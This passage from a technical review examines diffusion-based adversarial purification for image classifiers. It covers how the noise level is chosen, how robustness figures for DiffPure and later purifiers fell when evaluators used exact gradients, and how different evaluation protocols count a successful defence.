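$$\|\hat x(0)-x\|\;\le\;\sigma\,C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s+\|\epsilon_a\|$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the adversarial perturbation, $\sigma$ is the noise strength at $t^*$, and $\gamma$ is half the integral of the noise rate $\beta$ from 0 to $t^*$. The constant $C_\delta$ depends on $\delta$ and the number of colour values in the image. The theorem assumes that the norm of the network's score is at most $C_s/2$.

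The proof splits the reverse process into two parts. The first rescales the image and adds fresh noise. On its own, it would return the attacked image plus independent Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ from each of the forward and reverse processes, which gives the terms $\|\epsilon_a\|$ and $\sigma C_\delta$. The second is the score's contribution, which the proof bounds using only its largest possible norm.

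So the proof never uses the score's tendency to point towards clean images. The same bound would hold for an untrained network, provided its outputs stayed within the assumed limit. The perturbation also adds its full size to the bound at every noise level, and the other terms only grow with $t^*$. The bound is therefore smallest at $t^*=0$, where no purification takes place and the output is the attacked image itself.

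The theorem's bound is also numerically loose. For CIFAR-10 at $t^*=0.1$ and 95% confidence, $\sigma C_\delta$ alone is about 27 on the −1 to 1 scale, while the perturbation is at most 3.5. Liu and Wei measured an average distance of at most about 7 on that scale after random multi-step purification. The gap is mostly due to the trained network, which the theorem does not account for.

It is still plausible that an intermediate noise level works best, and the toy example supports this. But neither this theorem nor the one on divergence determines that level or guarantees that it works well, so the case for using it depends on experiments.

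### What the sweeps found

Nie and colleagues varied $t^*$ on CIFAR-10 against three attacks. Two changed colour values within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 or an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and the third, StAdv, shifted pixels slightly. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Robust accuracy rose and then fell against every attack, with the best $t^*$ between 0.075 and 0.15. StAdv needed the most noise. The paper's main results use 0.1 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.075 for $\ell_2$, but its discussion of this experiment swaps the two values. The swap seems to be a mistake, because Nie and colleagues explain in the same passage that the $\ell_2$ attack disturbs the image least and so should need the least noise.

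The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is fairly mild in this range. Raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%, under an attack that only approximates the purifier's gradients. Setting $t^*=0.1$ was ample to remove the changes made by an $\ell_\infty$ attack computed on the classifier alone. The classifier got every attacked image wrong without purification, which restored accuracy to 89.6%, about the same as on clean images.

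Faces tolerated much more noise. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, Nie and colleagues tested $t^*$ of 0.4 and 0.5 against perturbations of up to 16/255. For a classifier that detected glasses, clean accuracy was 93.9% at 0.4 and 93.8% at 0.5, and robust accuracy was 89.5% and 90.6%. For a smile classifier, the extra noise lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 87.6%, and robust accuracy reached only 59.1%. The diffusion model had learned to generate only faces, so it still produced a face after heavy noise. Large, distinct details such as glasses probably survived better than small ones such as the corners of a mouth.

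Lee and Kim repeated the sweep on CIFAR-10 with a stronger attack, from 30 to 300 steps out of 1,000. Clean accuracy again fell as the noise increased, while robust accuracy peaked near step 200, at about twice the $\sigma$ of DiffPure's main setting. Stronger attacks may call for more noise, but the two sweeps also differed in how they removed it. Lee and Kim's purifier took five large steps instead of one small step at a time.

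The best sampler also changed with the noise level. At step 100, robust accuracy was 44.8% with the random DDPM sampler and 37.2% with the deterministic DDIM sampler, each against an attack that went through that sampler. At step 200 the two samplers were nearly equal, at 50.4% and 51.3%, and beyond that DDIM did better on both clean and attacked images. Averaging recovers some of the clean accuracy lost to heavy noise: at step 200, combining 40 purification runs per image raised clean accuracy by 8.2 points and left robust accuracy about the same.

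For a classifier that is already robust, the best noise level may be zero. Lee and Kim put their purifier in front of an adversarially trained network with 69.0% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell to 58.2% when they purified at 100 steps and to 53.0% at 200 steps, probably because the noise removes evidence for the label that the robust network could have used despite the attack. Nie and colleagues had reported a gain from a similar combination, but under their own weaker attack.

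Adding more noise also makes purification slower if the purifier runs every denoising step. On Nie and colleagues' hardware, one CIFAR-10 image took 5.1 seconds at $t^*=0.05$, 10.6 at 0.1 and 15.4 at 0.15. The classifier alone took 0.055 seconds.

### Why nobody can tune the level in advance

Developers normally choose a setting like $t^*$ by trying several values on held-out data. Clean images don't work for this, because more noise always lowers accuracy on them, so the best value is always $t^*=0$. Attacked images give a more useful value, but only for the attack that produced them.

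The toy example shows why a noise level chosen for one attack may be wrong for another. Tuning against the perturbation of the detail coordinate would give $\sigma=0.25$, which would lose a fifth of the images when the attacker moved along the class coordinate. Nie and colleagues tried a single compromise, $t^*=0.125$, with one classifier against all three of their attacks. Accuracy was 70.0% against the $\ell_\infty$ attack, 70.9% against an $\ell_2$ attack with a doubled budget of 1, and 55.0% against StAdv. This was much better than networks trained against only one of those attacks, whose accuracy on the others fell as low as 0.1%. So a rough setting can carry over to unseen attacks, although these figures come from an attack method that later work found too weak.

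They also tried drawing $t^*$ at random for each input, so that no single value had to be right. Average robust accuracy was 70.6% with $t^*$ fixed at 0.1, 72.1% when it varied by up to 0.015 either side, and 69.2% when it varied by up to 0.025. The run-to-run variation in the two random settings was 1.5 and 2.7 points, so neither change means much.

Developers also have to choose the noise level separately for each kind of data. In the final rounds of Lee and Kim's schedule, the noise goes up to step 80 for photographs of house numbers, 125 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNet. Natural corruptions such as fog are easier to handle than attacks in one respect, because they don't adapt to the defence and developers can collect examples in advance. But developers still don't know how thick the fog will be in a new image.

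### The noise level at which the class changes

The sweeps measure accuracy after purification but not how the picture changes. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) studied this directly in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*. In effect, they ran the DiffPure procedure on unattacked ImageNet photographs at many noise levels, with a diffusion model that was not given the class.

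With little noise, only fine details changed, such as the eyes of a leopard. With more noise, the class changed abruptly, but features of the old image appeared in the new one. A dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

Sclocchi and colleagues compared a ConvNeXt classifier's responses to 10,000 original photographs and their regenerated versions, layer by layer. Responses in the early layers, which detect edges and textures, gradually became less similar as the noise increased. The final class scores stayed similar until around step 500 of 1,000, then diverged sharply. Beyond that point, the early layers' responses were the most similar. By contrast, Ho and colleagues, who introduced DDPM, had concluded from individual examples that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features.

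Sclocchi and colleagues explain why the class is lost so suddenly with an artificial model in which a tree of features generates the data. The class label at the top produces two features, each of these produces two smaller features, and so on down to the visible data. In one version there are 32 possible features at every level, and each can produce 8 different pairs at the level below, so only a quarter of all conceivable pairs occur. A denoiser that uses these rules can correct errors, because most wrong guesses lead to a pair that cannot exist.

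Let $p$ be the probability that the denoiser gives to the correct feature at one level. For these numbers, their theory gives the probability one level higher as approximately

$$p'=\frac{p^2+0.007\,(1-p^2)}{p^2+0.25\,(1-p^2)}$$

Suppose the denoiser assigns 35% probability to the correct value of each feature at the bottom of the tree after we add noise. Applying the formula ten times, once per level, raises this to about 97% at the top, so the class is very likely to be preserved. If the probability starts at 25%, it shrinks at every level and ends at about 3%, which is chance for 32 classes. The threshold is near 29%, and the transition is sharper in deeper trees. The features at the bottom have no such threshold and become gradually less certain as noise increases.

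For purification, this makes it fairly safe to assume that the label survives noise up to a point, since evidence scattered over a whole object can compensate for damage to each part. But an adversarial perturbation consists of low-level detail, which fades gradually, so we should not expect a noise level at which every trace of the attack suddenly disappears while the class is still intact.

Step 500 is not a safe limit in practice. The experiment tracked the similarity of class scores for a typical image, not accuracy, and many ImageNet classes differ less than a dog and a jaguar do. Nie and colleagues measured 67.8% clean accuracy with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at $t^*=0.15$, while Gao and colleagues measured 76.6% for the same type of network without purification. By that comparison, purification had already lowered accuracy by about nine points at less than a third of the way to the transition.

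*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory predicting that neighbouring parts of an image or text change together in blocks, and that the blocks are largest at the noise level where the class switches. Experiments with a text diffusion model and an ImageNet model agreed, at least qualitatively. Near that level, a failed purification is therefore likely to change a whole object or a large part of it. The result can look like a natural photograph of something else, so a user could not spot the error by checking whether the output looks natural.

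### Repeating, amplifying and varying the noise

One way to avoid the trade-off is to add a little noise many times. In the toy example, each round at $\sigma=0.05$ halves the perturbation of the detail coordinate, so four rounds reduce it from 0.3 to about 0.02, with almost no risk of losing the class. With an ideal denoiser, the first round also moves the attacked class coordinate from 0.2 back to +1, so a later round at $\sigma=0.25$ loses the class in 0.003% of cases instead of 21%.

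In Lee and Kim's experiments on CIFAR-10 with a fixed noise level of 100 steps, more rounds raised robust accuracy but steadily lowered clean accuracy. On ImageNet at 200 steps, a second round raised robust accuracy from 19.8% to 25.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. They also found that using less noise in the early rounds helps. Their final schedule for CIFAR-10 has eight rounds: four of 30 steps, two of 50 and two of 125. Combined with averaging over ten runs, it reached 90.2% clean and 55.8% robust accuracy, against 90.1% and 46.8% for DiffPure under the same kind of attack. Because the averaging and the schedule changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

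Each round of adding noise and then drawing a possible original is one step of a random walk through the space of clean images. By Bayes' rule, the walk visits each image in proportion to its probability under the prior. If the walk can reach every class, enough rounds at any noise level will return a random image unrelated to the input, which would explain why clean accuracy keeps falling with more rounds.

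*NADD* (Noise Amplified Diffusion Defence) instead raises $\sigma$ to 16, nearly fifty times the DiffPure level on CIFAR-10. Almost nothing of the picture should survive that much noise, so the method recovers it by pulling the image towards a target during the reverse process. The target is a short random distance from the input, far enough to avoid copying the perturbation exactly and near enough to keep the content. Each reverse step is a weighted mixture of the diffusion model's update and a move towards the target. The target's weight shrinks as the noise falls and drops to zero below a chosen level.

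The ablations suggest that the amplified noise matters less than the method's name implies. The effective noise level may instead be the one at which the pull toward the input stops. Clean accuracy hardly changed as the initial noise rose from 0.5 to 32, which fits with the pull supplying the content. When the pull continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the diffusion model rebuilt the perturbation. The best stopping points were $\sigma=0.434$ for $\ell_2$ attacks and 0.585 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Below these levels the diffusion model runs without the pull, much as in DiffPure. Both values lie between DiffPure's 0.34 and the 0.72 at which Lee and Kim found their peak.

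Still, *NADD* raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.8% with the eight-round schedule to 59.5% under the same type of attack, with equal clean accuracy. It also takes about one second per ImageNet image instead of 47. Its lead on ImageNet, 44.2% against 42.2%, is less certain because the higher figure comes from AutoAttack and the lower one from a PGD attack, which Lee and Kim found to be stronger against purifiers.

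Other methods adapt the noise level to the input. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes three. SSNI estimates a separate level for each input. Divide-and-Conquer uses two levels within one image: $t=0.4$ in the region that receives most of the downstream model's attention and $t=0.2$ elsewhere. On the usual schedule, these correspond to $\sigma$ of about 2.0 and 0.72. DiffCAP, which protects models that take both images and text, sets the level with a stopping rule based on the image's embedding, the list of numbers a vision model uses to represent the image.

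All of these methods must estimate the unwanted change from the input alone. This is easy in the toy example, because a detail coordinate of 0.3 or a class coordinate of 0.2 never occurs in a clean image, and a clean input could pass through with hardly any noise. Real perturbations are harder to recognise, and an attacker who knows the rule can try to keep the estimate low. Divide-and-Conquer also risks removing evidence for the label, because it adds the most noise to the region that the model attends to, which probably contains most of that evidence. When Lin and colleagues tested such methods on web-shop pages, estimating regions and noise levels gave no more robustness than using one fixed level for the whole page.

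## Robustness against attackers who know the purifier

The fourth premise, that an attacker cannot steer the denoiser, matters most when the attacker has both the purifier and the classifier. This is realistic because many purifiers use diffusion models that anyone can download. In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Later measurements range from 17% to 48%, partly because attacks improved and partly because evaluators counted different things as a success.

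### The 2022 result and its gradient

Nie and colleagues attacked 512 test images with AutoAttack, purified them with a diffusion model, and classified the results with a standard WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy was 70.64%, while the best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra data, had reached 65.24%. A diffusion model trained without attacked images therefore seemed to beat networks trained on this kind of attack.

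An attack on DiffPure needs a gradient through both the purifier and the classifier. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every network call, and DiffPure calls a large network 100 times for one CIFAR-10 image, so a straightforward attack needs roughly 100 times the memory of a single call. Most evaluators approximated the gradient instead.

The crudest approximation of the purifier's gradient is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). It runs the purifier normally, finds the change to the purified image that would most increase the classifier's error, and applies that change to the original input, as if the purifier returned its input unaltered. Nie and colleagues measured 81.40% robust accuracy under this attack. A surrogate gradient is the exact gradient of a different purifier that removes the same amount of noise in a few large steps. For their main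 result, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation from the purified image back to the noisy one. This takes very little memory, but it matches the true gradient only if the solver's numerical errors are small.

Checkpointing avoids the approximation. The software stores only the image and the random noise at each denoising step. It then goes back through the steps one at a time, recomputes each, and combines their derivatives by the chain rule:

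$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

Memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, though the recomputation roughly doubles the running time. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) timed attacks on DiffPure on the same hardware in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. The exact gradient took 18 minutes per image and the surrogate about 4. The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues had used to avoid computing the exact gradient, took 23.

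The purifier's randomness also makes attacks harder, because an attacker who follows the gradient from a single purification fits the perturbation to noise that will not recur. Evaluators therefore average the gradient over several purifications at every step of the attack, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Nie and colleagues averaged over 20 purifications per step, so a lack of averaging does not explain their high figure.

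### What better gradients found

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure using PGD with averaged gradients. Robust accuracy was 74.38% when they computed the gradients with the adjoint method and 46.84% when they used a surrogate. AutoAttack, which suits deterministic networks better than randomised ones, was weaker than PGD with the surrogate, leaving robust accuracy at 63.60%. The 2022 evaluation had used AutoAttack with the less effective adjoint gradients.

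Exact gradients moved the figure only a little further. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 purifications per step and measured 45.83%. Doubling the number of purifications gave 45.64%, and doubling the number of steps gave 46.16%, so this attack had probably reached its limit. Du and colleagues measured 45.69% with their own exact-gradient attack. They also repeated the adjoint attack on a small sample of images and found it had hardly any effect, lowering the defended classifier's accuracy from 93.33% to 88.33%.

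Kassis and colleagues traced part of the remaining disagreement to faults in software that was supposed to compute exact gradients. One fault was a rounding error that made the backward pass call the diffusion network at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others were averaging too few purifications and ignoring some of the routes by which the input affects the output. Once these faults were fixed, an attack of only 10 steps left DiffPure with 48.05% robust accuracy, compared with 62.11% in an earlier evaluation.

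These figures are roughly consistent. With 512 test images and an accuracy near 46%, the random choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 2 points, and with the 256 images that Kassis and colleagues used, it is about 3. The studies also used two sizes of classifier. An accuracy in the mid-40s fits all of them reasonably well, as long as the evaluator purifies each attacked image once.

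DiffPure kept a good deal of real robustness under this scrutiny, but other purifiers fared much worse. Du and colleagues attacked an energy-based purifier that takes 1,500 steps per image, and its robust accuracy fell from 54.90% under BPDA to 6.08% with exact gradients. Lee and Kim reduced the robust accuracy of DISCO, a purifier that uses no diffusion model, from 47.18% to zero.

### What each protocol counts as a success

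Suppose an attacked image fools the classifier on 30% of purifications. Most papers purify the finished image once, so it has a 70% chance of counting as robust. A worst-case protocol purifies it ten times and counts it as robust only if the classifier is right every time, which happens with probability $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. A majority vote over the ten answers fails only if more than half are wrong, so the image passes about 95% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other images.

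| Purifications on which the attack works | Passes with one draw | Passes all ten draws | Passes a majority vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | almost always |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 95% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |

A one-draw result estimates the average chance of a right answer. A worst-case result matters when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. A majority-vote result describes a defence that takes more computation, because the deployed system purifies every image many times before it answers.

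*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-case count to DiffPure with ten purifications per image. Under attack, the average accuracy over the ten, which estimates the same quantity as a one-draw test, was 42.54%, but only 22.66% of images passed all ten. With no attack, the average was 90.98% and 76.56% of images passed all ten. The 22.66% is therefore best compared with 76.56%, not with the usual clean accuracy of about 90%.

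The gap between 42.54% and 22.66% also shows that some attacked images nearly always survive purification while others nearly always fail. If every image had the same 42.54% chance of being classified correctly, almost none would pass ten times in a row. Wang, Fu and colleagues found that 46.3% of attacked images fooled the classifier on some purifications but not on others.

With exact gradients and ten purifications, Kassis and colleagues measured a worst-case robustness of 17.19%. Their protocol checks for success after every step of the attack, for up to 100 steps, and stops at the first wrong answer, so an image can go through up to 1,000 purifications before it counts as robust. An image with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each purification would still be recorded as a successful attack about 63% of the time. The 17.19% is a good estimate for an attacker with a very large number of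 tries, but ten submissions of one finished image would succeed less often than it implies.

Du and colleagues object to counting successes while the attack is still running. They prefer to save the attacked images and test them afterwards with fresh noise. When they tested DiffAttack, an earlier attack on DiffPure, this way, robust accuracy was 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with fifty, compared with the published 46.88%.

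In their fifty-draw test, Du and colleagues average the classifier's scores over fifty purifications and take the label with the highest average. Going from one draw to fifty lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75% and raised its clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33%. For a second purifier, which uses a different diffusion model and the DDPM sampler, robust accuracy fell from 40.20% to 35.29% and clean accuracy rose from 85.69% to 92.94%.

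Extra draws help with clean images and hurt with attacked ones because averaging makes the more common answer more certain, whether it is right or wrong. An attacked image that fools the classifier on 60% of purifications is classified correctly 40% of the time with one draw, but only about 10% of the time with a majority vote of fifty. But the extra draws mainly make the measurement steadier. When Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times, robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one draw and from 55.0% to 58.3% with fifty.

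The majority vote over ten purifications that Kassis and colleagues propose raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 17.19% under the worst-case count to 39.45%. This is still below the 48.05% they measured with a single purification, although that figure came from a much shorter attack. Voting stops attackers from benefiting by resubmitting an image until it works, but it does little for an image on which most purifications already fail.

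| Evaluation of DiffPure | Attack gradient | An image counts as robust if the classifier is right | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | on one purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | on one purification | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | exact | on one purification | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | on one purification | 45.69% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | on one purification | 48.05% |
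| Wang, Fu and colleagues | exact for one purification in ten | (average over ten purifications) | 42.54% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | on the average score of fifty | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | on a majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | exact for one purification in ten | on all ten | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | on all ten, after every attack step | 17.19% |

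The pattern is similar on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. Nie and colleagues reported 44.39% robust accuracy with the classifier WideResNet-50-2. Du and colleagues measured 33% with one draw on 100 images, and Kassis and colleagues measured 29.69% with a majority vote of eight and 12.11% in the worst case. Researchers still disagree about how evaluations should treat the purifier's randomness, as *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) notes, and some fix the noise so that the attacker knows it.

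### Does the attack steer the denoiser?

Kassis and colleagues report lower robustness and also argue that an attack with accurate gradients acts on the diffusion model itself, so the usual justification for purification no longer holds.

The attacker chooses a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $b$ to maximise the probability of a wrong label, averaged over the purifier's random outputs $\hat x$:

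$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le b}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat x\sim \text{purify}(x+\delta)}\big[P(\text{wrong label}\mid\hat x)\big]$$

The perturbation changes the first noisy image, which changes the diffusion network's output at the first denoising step and, through it, at every later step. The gradient therefore includes the network's response at each step. Kassis and colleagues state this as a theorem in which the network's weights depend on the input, so an attacker who chooses the input effectively chooses the weights.

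That wording needs care, because the weights stay frozen and only the input changes. The proof swaps the average and the derivative and then applies the chain rule, which would work for any differentiable purifier. The theorem is therefore good evidence that nothing in the design shields the diffusion model from a gradient attack, but it does not show how much an attacker can gain, which depends on the trained network.

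BPDA ignores how the purifier's output changes with its input, while an exact gradient accounts for it. Under a majority vote of ten, Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 72.27% against BPDA and 39.45% against the exact gradient. About a third of the images therefore withstood BPDA but not the exact gradient.

However, even a perfect denoiser would respond to its input. In the two-coordinate example, an attacker who moved the class coordinate from 1 to 0.2 made an ideal denoiser lose the class 21% of the time. A successful attack through the purifier therefore does not by itself prove that the diffusion network made an error. Errors do seem to matter a lot, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that attacks at this budget change the true label of only about one image in ten, while DiffPure loses more than half of the images. But some of those errors may come from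 the classifier, which has to classify purified images that differ slightly from its training data.

Researchers also disagree about how best to attack a random purifier. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that different purifications of one image can have different weaknesses, so their gradients conflict and averaging them cancels useful information. Their attack estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives those more weight. In their tests, it reduced average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% for ordinary PGD.

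Kassis and colleagues reply that an attack can change which runs of a steerable purifier fail, so there is no fixed set of vulnerable runs. When they gave both attacks corrected gradients, accuracy under a majority vote was 38.28% against the selective attack and 39.45% against the ordinary one, a difference of three images out of 256. On a guided purifier, the selective attack did worse than the ordinary one. Its original advantage may therefore have come mostly from faults in the ordinary attack's gradients.

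### Smooth, low-frequency changes

An ordinary perturbation varies sharply from pixel to pixel, so it looks like the noise that the purifier removes. Kassis and colleagues therefore tested changes that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels. At DiffPure's usual noise level on CIFAR-10, $\sigma\approx0.34$, averaging over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.04. A uniform shift of 8 colour levels across the patch is 0.063 on the same scale, which is larger than the remaining noise. The prior also offers less protection against smooth changes, because real photographs often contain gentle variation in light and colour.

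Majority voting did not help against these attacks. On CIFAR-10, with 128 purifications per image, robust accuracy was 2.73% for one classifier and 3.13% for a larger one. On ImageNet, it was zero for all three classifiers that Kassis and colleagues tested.

These figures do not belong in the table above because the attack has a different limit. It caps the difference between the original and attacked images as measured by LPIPS, rather than capping the change to each colour value at 8 levels. LPIPS measures visual similarity by comparing the features a neural network extracts from the two images. Kassis and colleagues took their threshold from earlier work that found such changes hard to see. If that threshold is right, an attacker can defeat DiffPure without visibly altering the picture, though the pixel changes could be much larger than the usual limit allows. Accuracy was only 0.78% even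 with an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure.

### Guided purifiers

Guidance pulls each denoising step towards the input and is meant to preserve the image's content. Wang, Lyu and colleagues' guided purifier scored 75.59% under BPDA, but Lee and Kim reduced this to 24.06% with surrogate gradients, compared with the 46.84% they measured for DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues found a similar gap under a majority vote of ten, with 16.80% for the guided purifier and 39.45% for DiffPure.

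A plausible reason is that noise partly hides the perturbation in the starting image, but the guidance reintroduces it by pulling the output toward the attacked image. The comparison with DiffPure does not isolate the effect of guidance, because the guided purifier also repeats its purification several times. Wang, Fu and colleagues measured almost no difference, with an average of 41.64% for the guided purifier and 42.54% for DiffPure, perhaps because their attack was among those that left the guidance out of the gradient.

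MimicDiffusion shows how large this error can be. It generates the output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that omits the guidance has no useful gradient. The published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. After Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient, accuracy fell to 25.78% with a majority vote of 128 purifications and 2.73% in the worst case.

### Newer purifiers and the TARO result

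Some recent purifiers replace the single pass of noising and denoising with an optimisation loop that repeatedly adjusts the image. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, present one that uses several noise levels at once. In each round, it adds weak noise to one copy of the image and stronger noise to another, then denoises both in one step. The estimate from weak noise, $u_f$, keeps more detail, and the estimate from strong noise, $u_c$, contains less of the attack. TARO combines them into a target,

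$$u=u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$$

and moves the image towards it. A value of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two estimates, while a larger value exaggerates the detail that only $u_f$ contains. The diffusion model and the classifier both stay frozen.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wesego and Rooshenas report robust accuracies of 88.27% with two noise levels and 88.57% with three, close to the roughly 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people. Both figures come from a PGD attack that uses a one-step approximation of the gradient through the optimisation loop. Similar shortcuts had made DiffPure look more robust than it was, so these figures may be too high.

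The paper also reports a stricter test, in which AutoAttack follows the gradient back through the whole loop. The version with two noise levels scored 71.09%, a drop of 17 points. An older optimisation-based purifier, Score-Opt-O, scored 74.22%, but the test used only 128 images, so the standard error is about 4 points and the two results are indistinguishable. AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD against DiffPure in Lee and Kim's experiments, and Score-Opt-O scored higher in this supposedly stricter test than under the approximate PGD attack (64.96%). TARO's accuracy could well fall further under PGD with an exact gradient, a test Wesego and Rooshenas do not report.

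Another version of TARO scored 87.50% in the stricter test. It adds a second model trained on generated examples of adversarial perturbations, so it loses purification's main advantage, that it needs no examples of the attack. This version kept 90.10% accuracy under the low-frequency attack, which reduced a DiffPure-style purifier to zero, although that test used only 64 images. In *ADBM*, Li and colleagues also use attacked images, fine-tuning the diffusion model to turn them into clean ones, and report an average gain of 4.4 points over DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

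TARO's best settings also depend on the attack. Without the additional model, its $\ell_\infty$ robustness was highest at $\gamma=1.5$ and fell to 55.79% at $\gamma=3$, while its $\ell_2$ robustness was highest at $\gamma=2$. Against $\ell_2$ attacks it scored 69.21%, below DiffPure's 82.11% in the same table. Adding a term that penalises disagreement between the noise levels raised the $\ell_2$ score to 88.99%, but all of these figures rely on the approximate gradient.

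Wesego and Rooshenas demonstrate the gradient problem on another method, CLIPure, which adjusts an image in the feature space of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Each adjustment uses a gradient that an attacker must differentiate in turn, and common software omits this calculation by default. CLIPure's two versions had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing part of the gradient, both scored 0.0%.

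### How much the attacker needs to know

Real attackers may not have every advantage these evaluations give them. Whether they can try repeatedly depends on the application. In Wang, Fu and colleagues' example of a login system, one success is enough for the attacker, but the system can lock an account after several failures. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam, phishing and abuse-image filters often cannot impose such a limit, because a sender can submit the same file again from elsewhere. A majority vote over several purifications reduces this risk but multiplies the computation. At Nie and colleagues' speed of 10.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, ten purifications run one after another would take nearly two minutes.

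DiffPure's robustness depends on whether the attacker knows the purifier. In Nie and colleagues' test, DiffPure restored accuracy to almost its clean level when the attacker had computed the perturbation on the classifier alone. BPDA is an intermediate case because it runs the purifier but does not differentiate through it. Du and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA as 80.39% with one draw and 86.08% with fifty. An attacker with full access to the classifier but only black-box access to the purifier would therefore do far worse than the main results suggest, at least with BPDA.

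Knowing a similar purifier may not be enough for an attacker either. Wesego and Rooshenas computed low-frequency attacks against a DiffPure-style purifier, then tested the same images on the TARO version with the additional model. Both purifiers use the same diffusion model, and accuracy with the TARO version was 94.7%.

A defence that uses a public diffusion model with standard settings is hard to keep secret, and 18 minutes of computing per image is not much for an attacker who wants to get one particular picture through. Kassis and colleagues suggest that a defender could keep part of the sampling procedure private. They add that this would have to make attacks actually harder, not just disrupt the gradients that the evaluation relies on.

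### Comparison with adversarial training

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure was more than five points ahead of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but the re-evaluations reverse that order. DiffPure has about 46% robust accuracy with one draw, compared with about 65% for their baseline networks and 75.28% for the most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. At this budget, a purifier also needs much more compute for each attacked image it gets right, because an adversarially trained network classifies each image with a single call.

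The gap on ImageNet is also substantial. For a ResNet-50 at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% robust accuracy with purification and fifty draws, while the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Nie and colleagues' table reached 37.89%. The true gap is probably larger, because the classifier got 90% of Du and colleagues' 100 test images right before purification, well above its usual accuracy.

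DiffPure does better against small $\ell_2$ attacks. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim measured 79.45% accuracy with PGD, and Du and colleagues measured 70.00% with one draw and 77.65% with fifty. In Nie and colleagues' table, adversarially trained networks of the same classifier size reached at most 78.32% without extra data. This attack is much weaker, though, than one that changes every colour value by 8 levels, which has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74 on the same scale, more than three times the budget here.

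The best argument for purification is still that it can protect against attacks nobody planned for. Nie and colleagues showed that networks trained on one type of attack can fail almost completely on another, while DiffPure did not. Their figures for DiffPure are probably too high because they relied on the adjoint method. But using a stronger evaluation, Li and colleagues also found that their fine-tuned purifier withstood unfamiliar attacks much better than adversarially trained networks did.

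Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier can make it less robust. Wang, Fu and colleagues tested a classifier with 60.0% robust accuracy on its own. Adding DiffPure reduced its average accuracy to 51.75% under the most effective attack, and its worst-case accuracy over ten purifications was about 35%. Lee and Kim had already found a similar loss with a different robust classifier.

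## Whether the robustness comes from denoising or from randomness

DiffPure keeps about 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under accurate attacks, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the diffusion model moves an attacked image back to clean data, which removes most of the perturbation's effect. Another is that each purification uses fresh noise, so the attacker has to optimize the image against a defense that will behave differently when it processes that image. If randomness is the reason, denoising would matter much less.

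Researchers can separate the two explanations by fixing the noise and giving it to the attacker. This means fixing both the noise added to the input and, with a random sampler, the new noise at every reverse step. The purifier then becomes a deterministic function whose gradient the attacker can compute.

If the robustness comes entirely from denoising, knowing the random draws should hardly help an attacker. In the two-coordinate example, the attacker's best move is to push the horse's class coordinate towards the truck, whatever the noise. If the robustness comes entirely from randomness, robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the draws should fall to about zero, the score of the same classifier without a purifier. For instance, if each draw leaves one of ten image patches vulnerable, an attacker who doesn't know the draw picks the right patch 10% of the time, and one who knows it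 always succeeds.

### Deterministic and random sampling

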